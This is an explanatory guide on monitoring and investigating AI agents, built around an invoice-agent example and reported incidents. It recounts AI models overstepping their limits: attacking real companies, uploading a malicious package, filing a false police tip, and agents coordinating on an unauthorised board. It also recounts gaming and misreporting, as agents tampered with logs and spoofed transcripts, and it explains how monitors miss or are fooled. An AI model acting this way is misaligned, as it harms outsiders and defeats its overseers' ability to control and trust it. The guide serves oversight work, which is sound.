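The ordinary monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused to assess any split-payment transcript under 40,000 tokens, apparently because it took the task for a request to help with money laundering. A pipeline should therefore treat a monitor's refusal as an alarm, because treating the missing score as a pass may let the most suspicious runs through.

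The 30,000-token figure shouldn't be taken as a fixed limit. The transcripts were artificial, and for three of the four faults, about half the text in the longest ones was padding. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 to 4.5, and current models can probably handle longer transcripts. A firm can find the limit for its own monitor by planting the same fault in transcripts of different lengths.

The comparison also gave the ledger an advantage. The researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each fault, telling the first model what kind of fact to look for. They gave the ordinary monitor only general instructions to find concerning behaviour, and told it that unauthorised actions were not suspicious in themselves. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better prompts rather than from dividing the work. Either way, a firm that knows which mistakes would hurt it most has good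 reason to ask its monitor about them directly.

### What to show the monitor

A monitor can read an agent's tool calls, the results, the visible reasoning, or all of these. More information does not always help. When Anthropic replayed its monitors on the records of three incidents, access to the agent's reasoning made one incident much easier to catch and another much harder.

In these incidents, Claude models working on security exercises had unintended access to the internet and attacked real systems. The exercises ran without the usual safeguards, so Anthropic tested afterwards what auto mode and its offline monitor would have done:

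| Incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions with the visible reasoning, and about 50% without it |
| An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts | 7% | Caught the incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |
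| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which persuaded the monitor that the agent's actions were acceptable. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which probably helps explain why it did so much better. Anthropic also showed each tool result to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that a monitor may judge evidence better if it doesn't first read the agent's interpretation of it.

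A firm that hid all reasoning from its monitors, however, would probably have missed the research model's incident. The offline monitor didn't flag the instructions, the tool calls or the results, and Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from those alone that the model had done any harm. Auto mode also did badly, perhaps because the attack looked so much like a normal security exercise, which it is instructed not to block.

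The replay covers only bad runs, so it doesn't show how often a monitor without the reasoning would flag harmless ones. Anthropic's classifiers for cybersecurity misuse would have stopped all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, but probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Many of those turns came before the model had reached the internet, so the classifiers would presumably have stopped a well-behaved agent on the same task too. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in such exercises because they flag too much.

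Each kind of material can help a monitor or mislead it:

| Material | What it can help a monitor notice | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Whether the user authorised an action | A vague request can seem to authorise almost anything |
| Tool calls | Payments, deletions and messages, whatever the agent's reasons | A wrong action can look routine |
| Tool results | Where a detail such as an account number came from | Planted instructions can steer the monitor as well as the agent |
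| Visible reasoning | Plans, doubts and harm that the actions don't make obvious | A bad justification can sound convincing |

The incidents suggest using two monitors, one that sees the agent's reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigating a run if either flags it. This could double the number of false alarms, from 10,000 to 20,000 in the earlier example. If that is too many, the firm could start with the runs that only the monitor without the reasoning flags, as in the Mythos 5 incident.

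Building the monitor on a different model from the agent's also helps, because copies of one model tend to share weaknesses. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

The logged reasoning for the €4,200 payment was "Supplier has new bank details. Use the new account." A monitor instructed to look for changed accounts would probably flag this reasoning, but one that receives only the tool calls has nothing to flag unless it can also check the supplier register.

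### Whether visible reasoning will stay useful

Monitors generally do better when they can read an agent's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors that could read it outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. One reason is that models often need to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard problem. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to need such steps, a monitor has a chance to read it.

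In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues called models' visible reasoning the most informative signal available for monitoring. They regarded monitoring actions alone as a minimum that works when the harmful actions are obviously incriminating. But they warned that visible reasoning was under significant pressure. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the report's list of more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, developers might adopt models that reason entirely in internal numbers, with no text to read. The experts disagreed about whether this would happen.

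Using test results that UK AISI had by December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best result among models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at following instructions to control what their reasoning shows and to avoid detection by monitors that see only their actions.

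The 40 minutes can't be converted directly into a level of risk. Competition problems are short and self-contained, while a harmful plan inside a firm's systems may depend on many things the agent has to discover. Agents that can reason without writing also don't necessarily do so often. Still, fewer tasks now force a model to put its plan into words, which weakens one of the main reasons for relying on visible reasoning.

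凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI also found this in their own tests: Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI found a marked decline in how well GPT-6 Astra could be monitored. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less trustworthy, because rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach the model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but discovered in spring 2026 that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the problem to several faulty settings and added technical safeguards. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when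 the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

A firm that buys access to a model may see less of what the model writes than its developer does. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gives customers a summary of the model's reasoning by default. For Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrote many of the agent's explanations between tool calls as shorter paraphrases. Anthropic does this to stop competitors from training on the text, but the paraphrase a customer's monitor reads may omit a sentence that would have revealed a problem.

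UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties. A firm can track at least one of them by running its monitor on the same set of known bad tasks, with and without the visible reasoning, each time it adopts a new model. If the reasoning used to raise the catch rate from 60% to 85% and now raises it only to 65%, the firm needs better checks on actions. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, so a firm shouldn't assume that a result for one model applies to the next.

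### Blocking or offline monitoring

Both kinds of monitoring can use the same model and the same instructions, but they differ in what they cost and what they can prevent:

| | Blocking | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits for each check | The agent doesn't wait, but the alarm may come after the harm |
| Evidence available | The run so far | The whole run, and other runs |
| Text to read in a 100-step run | Up to 10.1 million tokens | 200,000 tokens |
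| Effect of a false alarm | Interrupts the agent's work | Takes up a reviewer's time |
| Harm prevented | The blocked action | Later actions and later runs |

The token figures come from the earlier example in which each step adds 2,000 tokens. A blocking monitor that reads the full transcript before every action has to reread the earlier steps each time, while an offline monitor can read everything once. Model companies usually charge less for repeated text, and a firm can save more by checking only risky actions or by leaving out tool results, as auto mode does.

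False alarms also add up over a run. After both stages, auto mode's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's test. If a harmless run contains 100 checked actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996^100, or 33%. That would be far too many alarms for people to review, but auto mode usually tells the agent why it blocked the action and lets it try something else. Anthropic's new classifier for detecting attempts to break out of a test environment blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This stricter response makes sense where such an attempt is always serious, but it would be a nuisance in the invoice agent's ordinary work.

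A blocking monitor can stop an attack by catching just one of the steps it needs. If an attack needs ten steps and the monitor independently blocks each with a probability of 7%, all ten get through 48% of the time. If the probability is 55%, all ten almost never get through. These calculations overstate the monitor's chance of stopping an attack, because real errors aren't independent. A monitor that accepts a bad justification once will probably accept it again.

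An agent may try again after it is blocked. In a small number of replays by Anthropic, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company once auto mode had intervened, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user for approval, so Anthropic thinks such an attack is unlikely to continue without the user's knowledge. The user would still have to refuse, and people rarely refuse ordinary permission prompts.

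Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. This is encouraging, but it isn't a demanding test because the company built the monitors in response to those incidents. They might do better or worse against a different kind of attack.

Offline monitoring can't prevent the first harmful action unless something delays the action's effect. OpenAI's monitor reads a run within 30 minutes of its end. If an agent makes a bad payment in the first minute of a 40-minute run, the alarm could come almost 70 minutes later. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that waited for the end would have been far too late. For long runs, the firm should have the monitor read the transcript at regular intervals while the agent works. GovAI recommends that companies report the time between an attack and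 its detection, which would reveal such delays.

A late alarm can still prevent a good deal of harm. If the monitor flags the packaging supplier's new account in September, the firm can correct the agent's notes before the October payment and check whether other agents received the same email. Firms can also rerun offline monitors on old transcripts to look for new problems, whereas a blocking monitor gets only one chance to check each action.

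A firm can get much of the benefit of both by holding for review only the actions it can't undo. Anthropic has AI models review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists AI-assisted code review among its blocking measures. The agent can write and test code without interruption, and the check comes when the finished change is about to reach a real system. If the invoice agent prepares its payments as a batch, a monitor can read the full transcript before the bank releases the money, and the finance manager can use the monitor's warnings to decide which payments to approve.

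## Searching past records after an incident

A firm that discovers one bad run has to find out whether there were others. Once the finance manager knows about the packaging supplier's false account, someone has to search the records from earlier months for other payments to that account and for other agents that read the same email.

The most detailed public account of such a search comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 looked for past runs in which its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. It missed one incident the first time and later changed its explanation of those it had found.

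### The timeline

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it available. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers events up to the end of July, and Anthropic published a longer assessment in September. METR, which became involved in August, is a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems.

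| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's computer, and nobody noticed |
| From April | Three other models attacked real systems in separate incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its security exercises |
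| 24 July | It had found three incidents among 141,006 runs |
| 27 July | It contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| August | While assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, and in it the January incident |
| 9 September | It published the results of a search of about 481 million transcripts |

Anthropic searched its past records because another company had reported a similar problem, not because an alarm had gone off. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. The two affected organisations it could reach in July hadn't noticed anything either.

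An alert for any agent that repeatedly tries and fails to stop would probably have drawn attention to the January incident seven months earlier. The model had accidentally given its target computer an address that another machine was using, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and it tried seven more times. In the same run, it also found a way onto the internet, broke into an outsider's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information.

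### Seven runs among 481 million

The four incidents involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of the runs. The wider search covered transcripts from Anthropic's security testers, many other evaluations, training environments and sub-agents, and about one transcript in 69 million belonged to a known incident.

Anthropic first used a filter that looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and the numerical addresses of public computers. The filter passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. Human reviewers could not have done the same job:

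| What people would read | Transcripts | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 481 million | 40 million hours |
| A random sample with a 95% chance of including all four incidents | 473 million | 39 million hours |
| A random sample with a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven runs | 167 million | 14 million hours |
| Everything that the filter passed | 9.2 million | 770,000 hours |

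The third row, about 35% of all transcripts, follows from the sampling formula, since (1 − 0.35)^7 is about 5%.

Even the review in the last row would keep nearly 400 people busy for a year. Five minutes is also far too short to review a run like the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. That transcript contains 1,881 actions, and the model published the package only after about 1,400 of them. At five seconds per action, a reviewer would need more than two and a half hours to read it.

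If a model reviews the 9.2 million transcripts, people will have a manageable number left to check, provided that the model raises few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, staff would have about 9,200 to read, which would take about 770 hours at five minutes each.

### Why the first search missed an incident

Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic attributes this to using an agentic search, in which AI agents look for the relevant material. It chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

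Anthropic's choice of records may have mattered as much as its search method. It set out to examine the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about which runs had access, so its beliefs were a poor basis for the list. The January run took place in an environment from the same partner as the other three incidents, so a complete list of runs in that partner's environments would have included it.

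The wider search avoided this mistake by starting with nearly everything and looking in the transcripts for evidence of internet access. The invoice firm could make the same mistake by searching only the records of agents that are supposed to read the accounts mailbox. An agent in the sales department might have access that everyone has forgotten. The mail server's login list would show which agents actually opened messages.

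Anthropic found the missed set only because it had to assemble records for an outside investigator. A firm without one could ask a second person to list the relevant runs separately, then look into any run that appears on only one list.

Other organisations have made similar searches. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's experience is a good reason to treat any such first result as provisional.

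### What a search for known signs can't find

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is some evidence that the search worked, but four incidents are a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar incidents would be.

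The filter discarded about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. A harmful run could be among them if it left no web address in the text. For example, an agent might delete a colleague's files inside the company's network, or use a program that connects to the internet without printing the address. Reviewers who checked a random sample would probably miss a single harmful run unless the sample included most of the discarded transcripts.

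In the invoice case, searching for the account ending 7731 would find every payment to that account, but would miss a payment to a second account that the same fraudster had submitted under another supplier's name. Searching for every first payment to a new account would find both accounts, but also many genuine changes of bank, so the manager would have more phone calls to make.

#### The false police tip

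Some harmful actions look like ordinary work. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was the Philadelphia police's page for collecting tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases.

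A search for unexpected internet access would be unlikely to flag this run, because the agent was supposed to be on the internet. Filling in a form was also a reasonable example of a web task. To recognise the problem, a reviewer would have to consider who receives the form and what they would do with it. The agent's assignment was also risky, because an agent that performs made-up tasks on random real websites will eventually send somebody false information.

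CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after its submission. The police then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so it probably wasted no detective's time. But the police objected that real victims and grieving families were involved, and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that they also complained that nobody had told them for months.

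Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a report on this and other cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
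- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web-reading tool

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less serious than the four break-ins. That seems fair, but the delay would have mattered a great deal if the website had passed the tip to a detective.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it. The January break-in therefore created no such duty until August. This gives companies a perverse incentive not to search their records, since they may then have nothing to report.

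### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

A transcript shows what an agent did but may not show why. In July, Anthropic called the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The models had written that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation, and their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. On this account, the attacks were mostly honest mistakes.

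By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming the models as well as the security failure. In September it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was *recklessness*, or being willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims in July based only on what Claude said it believed.

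If the incidents were purely operational, closing the internet connection would be enough. If the models were also reckless, the company would have to change how it trains them and consider what they might do in other settings.

#### Comparing the reasoning with the evidence

The copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result in isolation classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

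The two figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while nobody asked the model during the run, and in 27% of actions it didn't address the matter. The copies also hadn't read the false statement about internet access, which gave the model a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain easily, because the model described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of actions.

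#### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can cut off a transcript at any step, add a question and have the model answer. Anthropic did this to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to upload the malicious package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger.

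Models' answers depend heavily on how investigators ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question promised that the operators wouldn't see the answer. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to attack the real company. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. The follow-up question was very leading, so the concession is poor evidence of what was driving the model during the attack.

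#### Rerunning a step with altered evidence

Anthropic also changed part of a transcript and had the model continue from that point. If a particular belief was driving the model's actions, evidence against the belief should change them. For Opus 4.7, the results were clear:

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | How often the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
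| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly always just reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted this. What mattered was whether it had permission.

Mythos 5 responded differently to stronger evidence that the internet was real. When it saw this evidence just before committing to upload the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45%, much as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live public system stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.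 This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation that the model attacked real systems only because it mistook them for simulated ones. If that were true, doubts about the simulation should have made it more cautious.

Reruns also made the one hopeful case less reassuring. In July, Anthropic had been encouraged that its internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 20 stretches about two times in three. But if the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

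An edited transcript never exactly matches the original situation. In longer reruns, another Claude model made up the tool results, which may have been unrealistic. The agent's earlier harmful actions also stay in the context and can encourage further ones. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise immediately before an action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action, it stopped only 40% of the time.

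#### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called *activations*. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into short descriptions and another that measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the descriptions suggested that the environment was real.

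This could mean the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the first tool can produce false details, and the second gives only scores for single words. Some descriptions also have an innocent reading. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise an argument the model was openly writing. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For this question, the reruns seem more useful, since they measure what the model does and don't depend on its account of itself. AI models graded many of the results, and people couldn't check them all, so differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

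The combined evidence makes a good case that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing, but it doesn't show that they knowingly lied. The operational failure also contributed, because none of these attacks could have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended.

### The order of an inquiry

These experiences suggest an order of work, which the invoice firm could follow once someone suspects the €4,200 payment:

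1. Preserve the records. Suspend automatic deletion and copy the logs to a place where no agent can change them.
2. Define the population. List every run that could be affected, using the bank's payments and the mail server's logins as well as the firm's own idea of what each agent can reach.
3. Filter the list. Search for the false account number, the fraudulent email and any other account that received money for the first time, then confirm that the search finds the September run that started the inquiry.
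4. Review what remains. Have a model read the transcripts, with and without the agent's visible reasoning, and have people read whatever it flags.
5. Test the possible explanations. Rerun the agent from the step before the payment, with altered evidence and no connection to the real bank.
6. Notify those affected. Send a first warning as soon as a reviewer confirms the harm, and the full explanation later.

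Investigators define the set of runs to search before filtering it, because a filter can't find a run that isn't in the set. A firm of this size can use a simple filter. With 50 runs each working day, it has about 12,500 transcripts a year, which a computer can search for an account number in minutes.

The firm could rerun the September transcript with an added instruction to pay only accounts on the register. If the agent avoids the false account in nearly all of 20 attempts, the original instructions were probably too loose. If it often pays the account anyway, the firm has a reason to distrust the model in other work too. The firm could also delete the email's request to use the new account but leave the bank details on the invoice. If the agent still pays the fraudster, the false details alone were enough to misdirect it.

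The warning shouldn't wait for these tests. The supplier and the bank need to know about the false account immediately, even if no one can yet tell them whether the agent made an error or misbehaved, and the bank may be able to recover the money. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after finding the July incidents, more than six weeks before it published its revised explanation.

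### What an independent inquiry has to establish

A company that investigates its own agents has an interest in the result. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks an inquiry should answer. Anthropic's September assessment covers most of them:

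| What METR wants to know | What Anthropic reported about its own incidents |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, in what conditions and with which safeguards? | Four models, in exercises with unintended internet access and without the usual safeguards |
| How did the agent's reasoning develop? | Mythos 5 became less willing to acknowledge real harm after it had chosen its plan |
| Did agents deceive people or work together? | It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal what they had done |
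| Would the agent have done worse in other circumstances? | In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, though this may not predict its behaviour on real systems |
| Did training cause the behaviour? | It found no single root cause |
| Will the planned changes deal with the cause? | Extra training on when to stop reduced biased reasoning in tests |

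METR says that to check such answers, outside researchers need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would also have parts of the training data removed in the deepest inquiries, to see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR accepts that researchers might do a narrower one to publish the basic facts sooner.

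Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 supports the case for this much access. Anthropic trained one version of the model with some deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and its alignment test results were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. An investigator with only the incident transcripts could not have discovered this.

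METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees who may share confidential information. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

METR published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies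 had nothing to do with their assignment. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

The investigators also found problems with the records. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work describes agents trying to tamper with logs as they attempted to trick the software that scored their test. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Before relying on transcripts, investigators therefore have to check them against records the agents couldn't alter, just as the invoice firm would check its log against the bank's list of payments.

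Six days is a short time for an incident of this size, and Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined which dates were in scope. The set that Anthropic missed shows the risk of letting a company decide which records matter. However, Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

Outside investigators don't always get such terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers that evidence was missing, but readers could not judge that evidence themselves.

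## Testing whether the oversight works

Anthropic found the January break-in seven months late, and only because it was assembling records for an outside investigator. A firm can learn sooner whether its oversight works by measuring how much of its agents' activity gets checked and how often the checks catch something bad.

The share of bad runs a firm catches is the share of runs its monitor reads multiplied by the share of bad runs caught among them. If the monitor reads 85% of runs, and the monitor and the reviewers behind it catch 60% of the bad ones among them, the firm catches 0.85 × 0.60, or 51%, of all its bad runs. The figure is lower if bad runs are more common in the unread 15%. They may well be, since a firm that didn't think to monitor an agent may not have thought to restrict it either.

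### Measuring coverage

The firm first needs a complete list of agents, including sub-agents, scheduled runs and anything still in testing. It should compile the list from sources outside the monitoring system, such as the model company's bill and the mail server's login records.

The firm can then count how many of a month's runs reach each stage of review. Suppose the bill shows 1,000 runs. The settings send 900 of them to the monitor, which finishes reading 850, and people open 10. Coverage is 85% for the monitor and 1% for people. The firm should repeat the calculation for tool calls, since the unread 15% of runs could contain half of all the actions.

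At OpenAI, coverage depended heavily on what people counted. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week test of the company's internal monitor by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives their estimates:

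| What they counted | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models that was eligible for monitoring | 75–94% |
| Internal Codex traffic that was eligible | 99.2% |
| Eligible Codex traffic that probably went unmonitored from May to July | About 10% |

"Eligible" means only that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach the monitor. The monitor missed the 10% because it skipped compaction events, a problem OpenAI's staff had already noticed and fixed during the test. Together, the Codex figures suggest the monitor read roughly 89% of the traffic. In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic was outside the monitor's coverage.

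The 75–94% figure also leaves out agents on an internal research service whose size METR couldn't establish, so the true share may have been lower. The monitor received nearly everything the agents saw, and it failed on less than 0.2% of requests. But it started reading only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay the check indefinitely by continuing to work. METR didn't have the access to find out whether any agent had done this. These findings describe the system up to 21 July. OpenAI has since expanded it, and METR hasn't measured the new coverage.

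#### Monitoring at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about their monitoring. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

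The report is a poor guide to which company watches its agents best, because METR tried not to invite comparisons. Companies could also redact information or leave the project without the public learning of it. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central, partly to protect its working relationships.

#### What the 44 incidents show

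METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides the strongest argument for improving coverage. It catalogues 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its limits and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if the companies had applied it.

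The way METR collected the cases makes this less reassuring. It took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, nearly all of them published by Anthropic, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. An agent that had erased its record would probably not appear in any of these sources. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. In the later attack on Hugging Face, agents did try to tamper with logs. The catalogue therefore supports monitoring more agents, but it doesn't show that agents can't hide what they do.

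### Planting test cases

Once the firm knows what its monitor reads, it can plant harmless test cases and count how many the monitor and reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these *canaries*. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. Someone outside the finance team writes the cases and keeps a sealed list of them. One might be an email in which a supplier announces a new bank account.
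2. The account in the email belongs to the firm, so a payment that gets through costs nothing.
3. The tester records whether the monitor flagged each case, whether the flag reached a person, and whether that person recognised the problem and stopped the payment.
4. Afterwards, the tester tells the reviewers what they missed and removes the false details from the agent's notes.

Suppose the firm plants 60 cases. The monitor flags 54, a second stage passes 48 of those to human reviewers, and they recognise 36. The whole process catches 60% of the planted cases, although the monitor alone flagged 90%. Half of the 24 missed cases were lost in human review, so a better monitor should not be the firm's first purchase.

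Planted cases can also test a monitor's ability to notice misbehaviour. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), an agent received an ordinary software task and a secret side task. The monitor saw the transcript and the main task, but not the instructions for the side task, and estimated the probability that something was wrong. METR set the alarm threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs. Using the same false alarm rate for every monitor makes them easy to compare, but a firm with 1,000 runs a day would get about 50 false alarms daily. The firm should test its monitor at the threshold it uses in practice.

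#### What a perfect score means

The formula for random samples of runs works here too. With 60 cases and a true miss rate of 4.9%, the chance of catching them all is 0.951^60, or 5%. So a firm that catches all 60 still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that it misses about one bad case in 20. Other results leave these upper limits:

| Cases planted | Cases missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
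|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but 60 versions of the same email about changed bank details are closer to one test than to 60. If the firm plants ten cases of each of six kinds of fraud, it learns about more weaknesses, but even with a perfect score on one kind, the miss rate for that kind could still be as high as 26%.

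#### When to plant them

Reviewers who expect a test, or who have just started work, will do better than usual. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so the firm should put some test cases late in long sessions and report those results separately.

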